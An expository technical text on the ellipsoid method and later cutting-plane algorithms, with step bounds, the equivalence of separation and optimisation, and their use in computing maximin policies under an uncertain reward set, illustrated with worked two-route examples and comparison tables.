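A separation oracle tests one point at a time, and the ellipsoid method chooses the points so that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions. Naum Shor, David Yudin and Arkadi Nemirovski developed the method in the 1970s for nonlinear optimisation. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan turned it into the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming. The method is slow, and de Oliveira Filho (2014) writes in *The Ellipsoid Method* that nobody uses it to solve practical problems. Its importance is theoretical, because it can be used to prove that many problems, including planning against a convex reward set, have polynomial-time algorithms.

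### Query, cut and enclose

Take first the simpler task of finding any point in a closed convex set P in n dimensions, where P lies inside a known ball of radius R. The method keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that always contains P. An ellipsoid has a centre a and a symmetric matrix A that gives its shape:

E(a, A) = {x : (x − a)ᵀA⁻¹(x − a) ≤ 1}

The eigenvalues of A are the squares of the half-lengths of the axes, so the starting ball has A = R²I, where I is the identity matrix. Each round then goes as follows:

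1. Query the oracle at the centre a. If it answers "yes", stop.
2. If it answers "no", it also returns an inequality c·x ≤ d that holds throughout P and fails at a. Since d < c·a, every point of P also satisfies c·x ≤ c·a, so P lies in one half of the ellipsoid.
3. Replace the ellipsoid with the smallest one that contains this half, and start again.

The new ellipsoid has a closed formula. With b = Ac/√(cᵀAc),

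a′ = a − b/(n+1)

A′ = n²/(n²−1) · (A − 2/(n+1) · bbᵀ)

The vector b runs from the centre to the edge of the ellipsoid on the side that the cut discards. The centre moves the opposite way, by 1/(n+1) of the length of b. The second formula shortens the ellipsoid along b and lengthens it slightly in every other direction.

For an example with n = 2, let P be the square of reward weights with 0.2 ≤ w₁ ≤ 0.4 and 0.5 ≤ w₂ ≤ 0.7, and start with the disc of radius 1 around the origin. The origin violates w₁ ≥ 0.2, which in the form above is −w₁ ≤ −0.2, so c = (−1, 0) and b = (−1, 0). The new centre is (1/3, 0). The new matrix has 4/3·(1 − 2/3) = 4/9 and 4/3 on its diagonal, which gives half-widths of 2/3 and 2/√3 ≈ 1.155. The ellipse is narrower than the disc but taller, and its area is 0.770 times as large. Two more cuts are enough to find the square:

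| Query | Centre | Half-widths | Area relative to the first disc | Violated inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 | w₁ ≥ 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.333, 0) | 0.667 and 1.155 | 0.770 | w₂ ≥ 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.333, 0.385) | 0.770 and 0.770 | 0.593 | w₂ ≥ 0.5 |
| 4 | (0.333, 0.642) | 0.889 and 0.513 | 0.456 | none |

The method discards some information here. The oracle's first answer ruled out every point with w₁ < 0.2, but the method cut through the centre and removed only the points with w₁ < 0. Versions with "deep" cuts use the oracle's own hyperplane and shrink the ellipsoid faster.

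### How many steps it takes

The step count follows from how much each cut reduces the volume. *Lecture notes on the ellipsoid algorithm*, from a course on combinatorial optimisation, derives this for the unit ball cut in half. That case covers all others, because a linear change of coordinates turns any ellipsoid into the unit ball and leaves ratios of volumes alone. The new ellipsoid has one half-axis of length n/(n+1) and n−1 half-axes of length n/√(n²−1), so the volume changes by the factor

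n/(n+1) · (n²/(n²−1))^((n−1)/2)

The inequality 1 + x ≤ e^x bounds both parts. The first is 1 − 1/(n+1), which is less than e^(−1/(n+1)). The second is (1 + 1/(n²−1))^((n−1)/2), which is less than e^(1/(2(n+1))). Their product is less than e^(−1/(2(n+1))).

Suppose P contains a ball of radius r. The ellipsoid starts with volume proportional to R^n and can never have less than r^n, because it always contains P. At a factor of e^(−1/(2(n+1))) per cut, the method must therefore find a point of P within

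2n(n+1) · ln(R/r)

steps. If it reaches this number without a "yes", P contains no ball of radius r.

The square in the example contains a disc of radius 0.1, so the bound is 12·ln 10, or about 28 steps, though the method needed only three. For n = 25 and R/r = 10⁶, the bound is 1300 × 13.8, or about 18,000 steps. Each cut shrinks the ellipsoid less in high dimensions because the new ellipsoid has to bulge out around the flat face of the half it encloses. In 25 dimensions, each cut discards half of the ellipsoid, but the new one is only about 2 percent smaller, and it can take 36 cuts to halve the volume. The bound is much less sensitive to the radii, and making r ten times smaller adds about 3,000 steps.

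### Why the set must not be flat

The outer ball is a natural assumption, and for reward weights in the box [−1,1]^k it has radius √k. The inner ball is less natural, but the search must be limited somehow. *Tight Lower Bounds for Binary First-Order Oracles for Convex Optimization* (2025) notes that over all closed convex sets the number of queries is infinite even in one dimension. On a line, for example, an oracle can answer "further right" to every query.

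Knowing a ball that contains the feasible set doesn't remove the difficulty. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver (1981) prove this in *The Ellipsoid Method and Its Consequences in Combinatorial Optimization* with thin needles in the plane. Each needle starts at the origin, points into the upper right quarter and has an unknown positive thickness. The task is to maximise x₁ + x₂ over the needle. Whenever the algorithm queries a point inside the current needle, an adversary swaps the needle for a thinner one at a slightly different angle that misses the point and fits every earlier answer. After any number of queries, a long needle and a much shorter one both remain possible, and their maxima differ by more than 1/2. Although every needle has an interior, no algorithm can tell the two apart without knowing how thin the needle can get.

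Completely flat sets have no inner ball. They arise when a designer fixes the scale of the reward by requiring the weights to add up to 1. The remedy is to run the method inside the flat subspace, if that subspace is known. In the two-route example, this means searching over q alone instead of over w = (q, 1−q).

### From finding a point to finding the best point

To maximise a linear function g·x over P, one can do a binary search over v, testing for each v whether P contains a point with g·x ≥ v. Each test adds that inequality to the oracle and needs its own run of the ellipsoid method. The course notes apply this to problems where all corners of P have coordinates 0 or 1 and g is an integer vector, so the optimal value is also an integer. They relax the threshold by 1/2 because the set of optimal points may be a single corner, which has no volume, so a search that shrinks volumes would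 never find it.

Objective cuts do the same job in a single run. If the centre a lies outside P, the method cuts as before. If a lies in P, the method records it and discards the half of the ellipsoid where g·x < g·a. At the end it returns the best centre on record. De Oliveira Filho shows that this point is within ε of the optimum after

2n(n+1) · ⌈ln(2R²‖g‖/(rε))⌉

steps, where ‖g‖ is the length of g and both balls have the same centre, the first query.

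The proof uses a region that no cut removes. Let x* be an optimal point. The cone with its tip at x* and, as its base, a disc of radius r through the centre of the inner ball, perpendicular to g, lies in P because P is convex. The oracle's cuts remove only points outside P, and objective cuts remove only points worse than a recorded centre, so the final ellipsoid contains the part of the cone near the tip where g·x is higher than at the best recorded centre. This part is a scaled-down copy of the whole cone, so its volume is proportional to the n-th power of the remaining gap in value. Since the ellipsoid's volume shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/(2(n+1))) per step, the bound on the gap shrinks by the n-th root of that factor, e^(−1/(2n(n+1))).

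Each additional decimal digit of accuracy therefore takes a fixed number of extra steps, again about 3,000 for n = 25. Grötschel and colleagues call this dependence on the logarithm of ε crucial because it makes exact answers attainable.

### Exact answers and bit length

The ellipsoid method only approaches an optimum, but its answer can be rounded to an exact one if the coordinates of P's corners are fractions with numerators and denominators below T. Two different such fractions are more than 1/T² apart, so at most one lies within 1/(2T²) of any given number. If T = 100 and the method returns 0.33331 for a coordinate, the exact value can only be 1/3. Grötschel and colleagues first change the objective very slightly so that only one corner is optimal, and that corner is also optimal for the original objective. They then run the method until it is close enough to that corner and round each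 coordinate.

The same limit T also gives the radius of the inner ball. A full-dimensional polytope with such corners, and with a known interior point whose coordinates obey the same limit, contains a ball of radius (2T)^(−n²−n) and lies in one of radius 2nT. For n = 25 and T = 100, the logarithm of the ratio of these radii is about 3,450, and the step bound for finding a point rises from 18,000 to about 4.5 million. The bound is still polynomial in n and in log T, the number of digits, which is why theorems about exact answers include the bit length of the problem. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025) states a bound of O(n³φ) oracle calls, where φ measures the bits needed for a single inequality. This bound doesn't depend on the number of inequalities, so the method can handle a set with 10^60 of them as long as each one is short and the oracle can find a violated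 one.

The method also needs high-precision arithmetic. The formula for b contains a square root, so a computer has to round, and the rounded ellipsoid might no longer contain P. Grötschel and colleagues make each new ellipsoid slightly larger than necessary and use enough digits to keep rounding errors within that margin. Their version takes N = 4n²⌈ln(2R²‖g‖/(rε))⌉ steps with 5N binary digits after the point. With n = 25 and 10⁶ inside the logarithm, this is 35,000 steps with 175,000 binary digits for every entry of the matrix. Ioannou, Travaglione and Cheung, in *Convex Separation from Optimization via Heuristics*, consider the method practically unusable because of such demands.

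### Separation and optimisation are equivalent

As with the reward sets above, testing a point is easy when a set is given as a list of inequalities, but optimising over the set takes a linear program. The reverse holds for a list of corners. Grötschel and colleagues prove that for convex sets with known inner and outer balls, a polynomial-time algorithm for either task yields one for the other. The planning problem needs both directions, because the agent has a test for the reward set P_R but only an optimiser, the planner, for the achievable set P_F.

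The ellipsoid method turns a separation oracle into an optimiser. For the converse, suppose we have an optimiser that, for any direction w, returns a point x in P that maximises w·x. To decide whether a point y lies in P, we search for a direction w in which w·y exceeds the maximum of w·x over P, using the optimiser to test each direction.

Shift the coordinates so that the origin lies in the interior of P. The highest score in P is then positive for every direction w ≠ 0, and we can scale w to make that score at most 1. The directions that satisfy this form a convex set, the polar of P:

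P* = {w : w·x ≤ 1 for every x in P}

The point y lies outside P exactly when some w in P* has w·y > 1. So it is enough to maximise w·y over P*, which the ellipsoid method can do if it has a separation oracle for P*. The optimiser for P provides one:

1. Given a direction w, call the optimiser. It returns a point x_w of P with the highest score w·x_w.
2. If w·x_w ≤ 1, no point of P scores above 1, so w lies in P*. Answer "yes".
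3. If w·x_w > 1, answer "no" and return the inequality w′·x_w ≤ 1. Every w′ in P* satisfies it because x_w belongs to P, and w itself violates it.

If the search finds a w in P* with w·y > 1, the hyperplane w·x = 1 separates y from P. If the maximum of w·y over P* is at most 1, y lies in P. P* contains a ball of radius 1/R and lies in a ball of radius 1/r, so the ratio of its outer radius to its inner radius is R/r, the same as for P.

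Ioannou and colleagues illustrate separation with the quadrilateral P whose corners are (0,1), (−1,1), (−1,0) and (1,−2), and the point y = (−7/8, −3/4). Suppose the search tries the direction w = (−2, 0.5). The optimiser returns the corner (−1,1), which scores 2.5, while y scores only 1.375. This direction doesn't separate y from P, but the corner gives the cut w₂ − w₁ ≤ 1 on all later directions. For w = (−0.8, −0.7), the best corner is (−1,0), which scores 0.8, while y scores 1.225. So y lies outside P, and −0.8x₁ − 0.7x₂ ≤ 0.8 holds throughout P but fails at y.

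A more direct search starts with w pointing from the origin towards y. Whenever the optimiser's point x_w scores at least as high as y, the search adds a small multiple of y − x_w to w, which tilts w away from x_w and towards y. Ioannou and colleagues tried this rule on a 15-dimensional problem from quantum physics and found that it performed well, though it may end without an answer. They also use the same idea to derive valid cuts for a polynomial-time search.

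*How to Sell Information Optimally* (2020) states a strengthened form of the equivalence, due to Cai and colleagues. In this form, whenever the search finds that y lies in P, y also lies in the convex hull of the points x_w that the optimiser returned along the way, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The reason is that the same search could be run on this hull, Q, instead of on P. Each x_w has the highest score in P, and therefore also in Q, so the optimiser could return the same points. The search would then make the same cuts and find that y lies in Q. This step needs the exact version of the method, whose guarantee depends on the bit length of the corners. The guarantee carries over to Q if the optimiser always returns corners of P, because all corners of Q are then corners of P. With a planner as the optimiser, the agent can attain given feature totals by mixing the policies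 that the planner returned.

Grötschel and colleagues give another construction that uses at most n+1 corners. It starts at any corner of P and follows the line through y to the point where the line leaves P. This exit point lies on a face of lower dimension, and the construction continues on that face with the exit point in place of y. After at most n rounds the exit point is a corner, and y is a weighted average of the corners used.

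The equivalence also implies that if optimising over a set is hard, so is separating over it. Karp and Papadimitriou (1980), in *On Linear Characterizations of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, used Khachiyan's result to argue that NP-complete optimisation problems can't have efficient generators of violated inequalities, because the ellipsoid method could use such a generator to solve the problem in polynomial time. In planning, if minimising a linear function over a set of rewards is NP-hard, then the set has no polynomial-time separation oracle unless P = NP, even if its description looks simple.

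### Cutting-plane methods with fewer queries

The ellipsoid method is a cutting-plane method. Such methods query a point, receive a cut and shrink a region that contains P. The ellipsoid method needs many queries because it discards the individual cuts and keeps only an ellipsoid around the region that remains. A method that keeps the whole remaining polytope can query its centre of gravity. By a theorem of Branko Grünbaum, any cut through that point removes at least a fraction 1/e of the volume, about 37 percent, in every dimension. For n = 25 and R/r = 10⁶, about 750 queries would then be enough, compared with 18,000 for the ellipsoid method. No method can do much better, because in the worst case the oracle always leaves the larger part of the region, and even halving the volume with every query would take about 500 queries. However, computing the centre of gravity of a polytope is so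 hard that *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work, describes the method as not implementable.

Later methods use a different centre that is easier to compute. The analytic centre is the point of the polytope where the product of its distances to all the cuts is largest. Pravin Vaidya's method uses the volumetric centre instead. Around each interior point, the distances to the cuts define an ellipsoid that fits inside the polytope and reflects its shape near that point. The volumetric centre is the point whose ellipsoid has the greatest volume. Vaidya also drops cuts that have become unimportant, which keeps the description of the polytope short. *An Improved Cutting Plane Method for Convex Optimization* (Jiang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compares the main methods. In the table, κ stands for nR/r, ω < 2.373 is the exponent in the time to multiply two matrices,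 and constant factors are left out.

| Method | Year | Oracle queries | Additional arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 1979 | n² log κ | n⁴ log κ |
| Largest inscribed ellipsoid | 1988 | n log κ | (n log κ)^4.5 |
| Volumetric centre (Vaidya) | 1989 | n log κ | n^(ω+1) log κ |
| Analytic centre (Atkinson and Vaidya) | 1995 | n log² κ | n^(ω+1) log² κ + (n log κ)^(2+ω/2) |
| Centre of gravity by random walk (Bertsimas and Vempala) | 2004 | n log κ | n⁷ log κ |
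| Lee, Sidford and Wong | 2015 | n log κ | n³ log³ κ |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2020 | n log κ | n³ log κ |

Progress since 1989 has come from reducing the arithmetic between queries. Vaidya's method depends on leverage scores, which measure how important each past cut is relative to the others, and recomputing them after every query accounts for most of that arithmetic. Lee, Sidford and Wong's *A Faster Cutting Plane Method and its Implications* (2015) estimates only the changes in these scores, using random projections. The errors add up, and keeping them small multiplies the arithmetic by log² κ. Jiang and colleagues remove this factor with a three-layer data structure in which fast, rough updates run continuously and slower, more accurate ones correct them at intervals. The saving is large when κ is exponential in n, as it is for exact answers. In the case above, where log κ is about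 3,450, log² κ is roughly 12 million.

The 2020 algorithm needs O(n log κ) queries and O(n²) further operations per query. The number of queries matches a lower bound that Nemirovski and Yudin proved in 1983, and Jiang and colleagues conjecture that the total running time can't be improved either. Work from September 2026 still relies on it. *Saddle-Point Problems with a Low-Dimensional Block Do Not Need Accurate Inner Solves* (2026) lists it as the latest of the modern cutting-plane methods. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) uses its query bound but computes the leverage scores exactly, which takes longer but makes the algorithm deterministic.

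In planning with an unknown reward, the number of queries matters far more than the arithmetic. Each query to the expert oracle requires a planner call, which may mean solving a large MDP, whereas a few operations on a 25×25 matrix take almost no time. Vaidya's 1989 method already achieved the optimal number of queries up to a constant factor. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) points out that cutting-plane methods need memory at least quadratic in the dimension, which is a serious obstacle with millions of variables but not with a few dozen reward weights.

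A simpler alternative gives up the logarithmic dependence on accuracy. In *A Simple Method for Convex Optimization in the Oracle Model*, Dadush, Hojny and colleagues (2020) apply the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which improves a weighted average one term at a time, to the inequalities that the oracle has returned. Their bound on the number of queries doesn't depend on the dimension, but it grows with 1/ε² and with (R/r)², which is 10¹² when R/r = 10⁶. In their tests on combinatorial, semidefinite and machine-learning problems, the method still compared favourably in iteration counts with the analytic-centre method and the standard cutting-plane method based on linear programming.

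## Computing the exact maximin policy with nested oracles

To apply the ellipsoid method to the maximin problem, an agent has to express it as a linear function to maximise over a convex set with a separation oracle. Huang and colleagues do this with one extra unknown, a number z that stands for the guaranteed return:

maximise z

subject to z ≤ μ·w for every w in P_R, and μ in P_F

For fixed feature totals μ, the largest z that meets these constraints is the lowest return over the reward set, so the optimal z is the maximin value. In the two-route example, rewards 1 and 2 give the constraints z ≤ μ₁ and z ≤ μ₂. Together, these imply the constraints for all blends of the two rewards. P_F is the segment between (100,60) and (70,90), and the best point on it is μ = (80,80), with z = 80.

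The program has only k+1 unknowns, but P_R contributes infinitely many constraints, and the agent has no list of inequalities for P_F. Huang and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that an algorithm can still compute a maximin policy in polynomial time, given an exact polynomial-time planner and a polynomial-time separation oracle for P_R. Their algorithm runs ellipsoid searches inside another ellipsoid search.

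### Testing whether feature totals are achievable

The planner optimises linear functions over P_F, so the equivalence of optimisation and separation turns it into a separation oracle for P_F. Huang and colleagues state the equivalence as Lemma 1 and this result as Lemma 2. The construction with the polar set needs an interior point, which P_F may not have. For example, if every state has exactly one terrain type and the process never ends, every policy's feature totals add up to 1/(1−γ), so P_F lies in a hyperplane and has no interior.

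A construction from auction theory avoids this requirement. In *Reducing Revenue to Welfare Maximization*, Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2013) consider a seller who wants each bidder to receive each item with a specified probability. The seller must determine whether any auction achieves these probabilities, using only an algorithm that finds the best allocation for given weights. In planning, feature totals replace the probabilities, and the planner replaces the allocation algorithm.

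To test a point μ, the oracle searches for weights w in [−1,1]^k and a number t such that

t ≤ μ·w − δ, and t ≥ μ′·w for every μ′ in P_F

where δ is a tiny positive number. Such a pair proves that no policy attains μ, because no policy earns more than t under w, while μ would earn at least t + δ. The oracle then answers "no" and returns the inequality μ′·w ≤ t. *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (2012), an earlier paper by the same three authors, describes this as minimising the best achievable score minus the tested point's score over a box of weights. The point is achievable if the minimum isn't negative.

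This search runs the ellipsoid method on the k+1 unknowns (w, t) and calls the planner at most once per query. The planner returns the best feature totals μ_w for the queried w. If t ≥ μ_w·w, the second condition holds for all of P_F. If not, the inequality t′ ≥ μ_w·w′ is a cut, since every valid pair (w′, t′) satisfies it.

Suppose the robot tests (90,80) in the two-route example. Under the blend (1/2,1/2) it would earn 85, but the planner finds that no policy earns more than 80, so the oracle answers "no" and returns μ₁ + μ₂ ≤ 160. The robot can achieve (90,70) by taking route A with probability 2/3, so no weights separate that point from P_F. The oracle can answer "yes" only after the search has ruled out all weights.

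The margin δ is needed because w = 0 and t = 0 would otherwise satisfy both conditions for every μ. It also ensures that the set of valid pairs is either empty or large enough to find. Cai and colleagues show that if μ lies outside the convex hull of the planner's answers, some w separates it from them by at least 4δ. This w can be a corner of a polytope whose inequalities have short descriptions, so the gap is a fraction with a bounded denominator. The pairs that satisfy the first condition and all the cuts then fill at least a box of volume δ^(k+1)/(4^(k+1)·k^k). Once the ellipsoid is smaller than this box, no separating weights exist.

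### Testing a guarantee

With an oracle for P_F, Huang and colleagues' Algorithm 2 can test a pair (μ′, z′) against the whole program:

1. Query the oracle for P_F at μ′. If it answers "no", return its hyperplane.
2. Otherwise, find the weights w* in P_R that minimise μ′·w, using the ellipsoid method and the separation oracle for P_R. Let V = μ′·w* be this lowest return.
3. If z′ ≤ V, answer "yes".
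4. If z′ > V, answer "no" and return the constraint z ≤ μ·w*.

The constraint in step 4 is valid because w* belongs to P_R, which makes the constraint one of the program's own. Suppose the robot tests the totals (90,70) with a claimed guarantee of 75. The first step accepts the totals. Their worst case is reward 2, which gives 70. This is less than 75, so the algorithm answers "no" and returns the constraint z ≤ μ₂. For (80,80) and a guarantee of 80, it answers "yes".

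An outer run of the ellipsoid method solves the linear program, using Algorithm 2 as its separation oracle. The feasible set is flat whenever P_F is. Cai and colleagues' version of the method detects this and continues in a lower-dimensional space. Because the corners of P_F and P_R have short descriptions, the method can round its result to an exact solution (μ*, z*).

### Recovering the policy

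The solution μ* lists how much of each feature the best policy collects, but it doesn't tell the agent how to act. Huang and colleagues' Lemma 3 applies the strengthened form of the equivalence: when the oracle for P_F answers "yes" to a point, the planner has already returned policies whose mixture attains it. The agent therefore runs the membership test once more on μ* and records the policies π₁, …, π_ℓ that the planner returns, along with their feature totals μ₁, …, μ_ℓ. A small linear program then finds non-negative probabilities that satisfy

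p₁ + … + p_ℓ = 1 and p₁μ₁ + … + p_ℓμ_ℓ = μ*

Such probabilities must exist, because otherwise the box of separating pairs would satisfy every cut the search made, and the final ellipsoid would have to contain a box larger than itself.

For μ* = (80,80), the planner returns route A for some queried weights and route B for others, and the program finds the same probabilities as before, 1/3 and 2/3.

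The small program has k+1 equations, so it has a solution with at most k+1 positive probabilities. With five terrain types, the agent needs to mix at most six deterministic policies, however many states there are. It can draw one of them at the start or convert the mixture into a single stationary policy. Grand-Clément notes that randomised policies can be hard to justify to practitioners, for example when the actions are medical treatments. If the agent draws a policy at the start, it randomises only once.

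### What Theorem 1 assumes

The planner has to be exact. If it returned a slightly suboptimal policy for some w, the membership test might accept a pair (w, t) even though another policy earns more than t. The resulting cut could remove achievable feature totals, including the optimal ones. Policy iteration is exact for finite MDPs, while value iteration generally only converges towards the optimal values.

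The reward also has to be linear in features the agent knows. A designer can represent any reward that depends on the state by giving each state its own feature, but k is then the number of states, and the number of planner calls grows quickly with k.

Finally, the algorithm needs an upper bound on the number of bits in the problem's description. This bound determines δ and how long the algorithm searches before it answers "yes". Lemma 4 gives the bound for P_F, using a description of P_F as a system of linear equations and inequalities. The system consists of the conservation law for state-action frequencies and the formula that turns frequencies into feature totals. Its coefficients depend only on the starting and transition probabilities, the discount factor and the features, so they are short if these numbers are. The frequencies of a deterministic policy solve a system with one equation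 per state, and Cramer's rule bounds the number of bits in the solution.

The algorithm needs a bound on the bit length of the transition probabilities but not their values, so Huang and colleagues allow a model-free planner, which learns from experience without a model of the transitions. In practice, such planners rarely return the exactly optimal policy that the first assumption requires.

The running time also depends on the size of the environment, through the bit length of the description. Huang and colleagues take this length to be of order (b + f)(|S||A| + k), where b is the number of bits per transition probability, f is the number of bits per state's features, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The program has k+1 unknowns regardless of the number of states, but a larger environment requires a more precise search.

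### The cost of nesting

Let L be the logarithmic precision term in the ellipsoid method's step bound. The outer search has k+1 unknowns and takes on the order of k²L steps. Each step tests a point for membership in P_F, which takes up to order k²L planner calls, so the total is of order k⁴L² planner calls. Minimising over P_R adds order k²L queries to the reward oracle in each outer step. If an expert defines P_R, each of these queries also requires a planner call, but the total remains of order k⁴L².

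This count uses one L for both levels, which favors the nested method. The inner search must distinguish achievable points from points just outside P_F, and the more digits the tested point has, the smaller the margin it must detect. The centres of the outer ellipsoids can have many digits. Some inner searches end early, because the oracle can answer "no" as soon as it finds separating weights.

One reviewer of the paper by Huang and colleagues asked how many planner calls each of its two algorithms needs. The published version gives such a count for follow-the-perturbed-leader, but only a polynomial-time guarantee for Theorem 1. Replacing both ellipsoid searches with a modern cutting-plane method would reduce the number of planner calls to order k²L², since each search would then take kL queries, up to logarithmic factors.

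### Searching over rewards instead

The nested algorithm discards much of what it computes. P_F is the same in every membership test, so all feature totals that the planner has returned remain achievable, but each test starts with a new ellipsoid. An agent can avoid the inner search by looking for the worst reward weights first. Huang and colleagues don't consider this alternative.

Let V(w) be the highest return that any policy earns under the weights w, so V(w) = max over μ in P_F of w·μ. By the minimax theorem, the maximin value is the minimum of V over P_R. V is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove convexity using the value iteration equations and also show that V is piecewise linear. They study how to maximise an agent's lowest return across several reward functions,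 which is the maximin problem with a finite list of candidate rewards.

One planner call at w gives both V(w) and a cut. If the planner returns μ_w, then V(w′) ≥ μ_w·w′ for every w′, because the policy behind μ_w remains available under other rewards. Weights with μ_w·w′ > μ_w·w are therefore worse for the adversary than w, and the search can discard them. A single ellipsoid search over the k weights then works as follows:

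1. Query the separation oracle for P_R at the centre w.
2. If it answers "no", cut with the inequality it returns and record this inequality.
3. If it answers "yes", run the planner on the agent's MDP with the weights w, record the policy and its feature totals μ_w, and keep the half of the ellipsoid where μ_w·w′ ≤ μ_w·w.

With one expert, a step takes one planner call if w lies outside P_R and two if it lies inside. The whole search takes on the order of k²L calls.

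This finds the worst weights, but an optimal policy for those weights may be a poor answer to the maximin problem. In the two-route example, routes A and B both earn 80 under the worst blend, (1/2,1/2), so the planner may return A, which guarantees only 60. Park and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, whose rewards under two reward functions are (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1). The worst weights are again (1/2,1/2), and a planner that returns a deterministic policy picks the first or the second action. Either one guarantees 0, while an even mixture of the two guarantees 1.5/(1−γ), or 15 for γ = 0.9. Even the third action alone would guarantee 10, but the planner doesn't pick it because it earns less under the blend.

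Park and colleagues solve this by adding a bonus for random behaviour, which leaves exactly one optimal policy for each w. With a bonus weight of 0.1, their formula gives each of the first two actions a probability of 49.8 percent and the third 0.3 percent. The policy approaches the exact mixture as the bonus shrinks. However, the method requires a planner that can handle the bonus, and the bonus slightly changes the problem.

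### Recovering the mixture from the cuts

The agent can instead use the cuts from the search, which works with an ordinary planner. Let μ₁, …, μ_m be the feature totals that the planner returned. Let c_j·w ≤ d_j be the inequalities recorded for P_R, together with those of the box [−1,1]^k. They define a polytope W that contains P_R. The agent then looks for the mixture of recorded policies with the highest guarantee over W. Linear programming duality turns this into one small program:

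maximise −Σ_j y_j d_j

subject to Σ_i p_i μ_i + Σ_j y_j c_j = 0, Σ_i p_i = 1, and all p_i and y_j non-negative

The p_i are the mixing probabilities, and the y_j prove the guarantee. Let μ̂ = Σ_i p_i μ_i be the mixture's feature totals. Every w in P_R satisfies all the recorded inequalities, so

μ̂·w = −Σ_j y_j c_j·w ≥ −Σ_j y_j d_j

The right side is the program's optimal value v, so the mixture earns at least v under every reward in P_R. This guarantee holds even if the agent stops early, because the cuts enclose P_R at every stage. However, stopping early can lower v, because it leaves W larger and the list of policies shorter.

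It remains to show that v gets close to the maximin value. Let B be the lowest V(w) that the search has found at a point of P_R. The maximin value lies between v and B. Suppose v < B − α for some accuracy α > 0. Then, by the minimax theorem for the recorded policies and W, every recorded policy earns less than B − α under some weights w° in W. No cut has removed w° or a small ball near it.

To find this ball, let P_R contain a ball of radius r, and let D be the difference between the highest and lowest values of V on P_R. Move every point u of that ball most of the way towards w°, to (1−λ)w° + λu with λ = α/(D+α). The new points satisfy all the inequalities for P_R, because w° and u do. Under these weights, a recorded policy earns at most

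(1−λ)(B−α) + λ(B+D) = B

The search discards only weights under which some recorded policy earns more than V(w) at a queried point w, and V(w) is at least B. The small ball therefore survives every cut. Its radius is λr, so if the starting ball has radius R, the ellipsoid is too small to contain it after

2k(k+1) · ln(R(D+α)/(rα))

steps. By then B − v is at most α, and the mixture is within α of the maximin value.

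The argument uses only volumes, so it also holds for faster cutting-plane methods, which need order kL steps up to logarithmic factors. P_F may be flat, but P_R must have an interior, or the search must take place within the flat subspace that contains P_R. The agent doesn't need to know r or D in advance, because it can solve the small program from time to time and stop when B − v is small enough.

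Consider again the expert who drives route A with tolerance 25, and rewards w = (q, 1−q). A first query at q = 0 returns the constraint q ≥ 1/12. With one unknown, the search simply halves the remaining interval, here [1/12, 1]:

| Query | Expert oracle | Planner's route | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | "no", q ≥ 1/12 | not called | – |
| q = 13/24 | "yes" | A | 81.67 |
| q = 5/16 | "yes" | B | 83.75 |

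The planner has now returned both routes. The small program mixes them with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 and obtains v = 80, while the lowest value of V so far is 81.67. The mixture is already optimal, but these bounds show only that the maximin value lies between 80 and 81.67. One more planner call at q = 1/2, where both routes earn 80, lowers the upper bound to 80.

The search can also find the exact policy that Theorem 1 guarantees. If the planner returns deterministic policies and the reward oracle returns inequalities with short descriptions, both v and the maximin value come from systems of k+1 linear equations with short coefficients. They are therefore fractions with denominators below a known limit T. As in the rounding argument for the ellipsoid method, v must equal the maximin value once α is below 1/T², and the small program's mixture is then an exact maximin policy.

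| | Nested search | Search over rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | (μ, z) outside, (w, t) inside | w |
| Planner calls with the ellipsoid method | order k⁴L² | order k²L |
| Planner calls with modern cutting planes | order k²L² | order kL |
| Rewards for which the agent's own MDP must be solved | any in the box | only those in P_R |

The last row can matter in practice because the nested search may run the planner on a reward that the designer has already excluded, such as one that favors driving through flower beds. A planner that learns by trying out policies in the real world would then have to practice this behavior.

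### How much of this is already published

The main step, recovering a solution from weighted cuts, is well established in optimisation. Nemirovski, Onn and Rothblum (2007), in *Accuracy Certificates for Computational Problems with Convex Structure*, assign a non-negative weight to every cut of an ellipsoid search, including those from the separation oracle. The objective cuts' weights sum to 1, and the full set of weights certifies a lower bound on the minimum. In planning, the objective cuts' weights are the mixing probabilities p_i, and the weights of the reward oracle's cuts correspond to the y_j.

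Nemirovski and colleagues obtain the weights during the search with about 10 percent more work per step. The search then certifies its accuracy after at most a constant times 4n² ln(R/r + D/α) oracle calls in n dimensions. Conversely, they prove that for broad classes of problems, such as all continuous convex functions on a set known through a separation oracle, any algorithm that always stops with a correct accuracy bound has collected enough information to build such weights. They prefer cutting-plane methods for precise solutions to problems with a few dozen variables and very many constraints. Most reward sets in this kind of planning fit that description.

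Cox, Juditsky and Nemirovski (2013), in *Dual subgradient algorithms for large-scale nonsmooth learning problems*, state the recovery step in a form that applies directly to the planning problem. They maximise over a set for which they have only a linear optimiser, just as the agent has only a planner for P_F. To do this, they minimise the dual function, which corresponds to V, and average the optimiser's outputs using the certificate's weights. The errors of the two solutions then sum to at most the certificate's accuracy bound. For their large learning problems, they use methods whose error falls only as the inverse square root of the number of steps. Gladin, Gasnikov and Dvurechensky (2023), in *Accuracy Certificates for Convex Minimization with Inexact Oracle*, construct such weights for a large class of cutting-plane methods that keep a polytope instead of an ellipsoid.

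The closest work on MDPs is *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues, 2022), in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping its totals of several others above given limits. Vaidya's cutting-plane method searches over the Lagrange multipliers for these constraints, calling the planner once per step. As in Park and colleagues' method, an entropy bonus makes the policy unique, and the planner must be accurate to about α² to reach a final accuracy of α. Recovery through certificates would avoid this loss of accuracy, but the paper says this approach "has not been realized yet".

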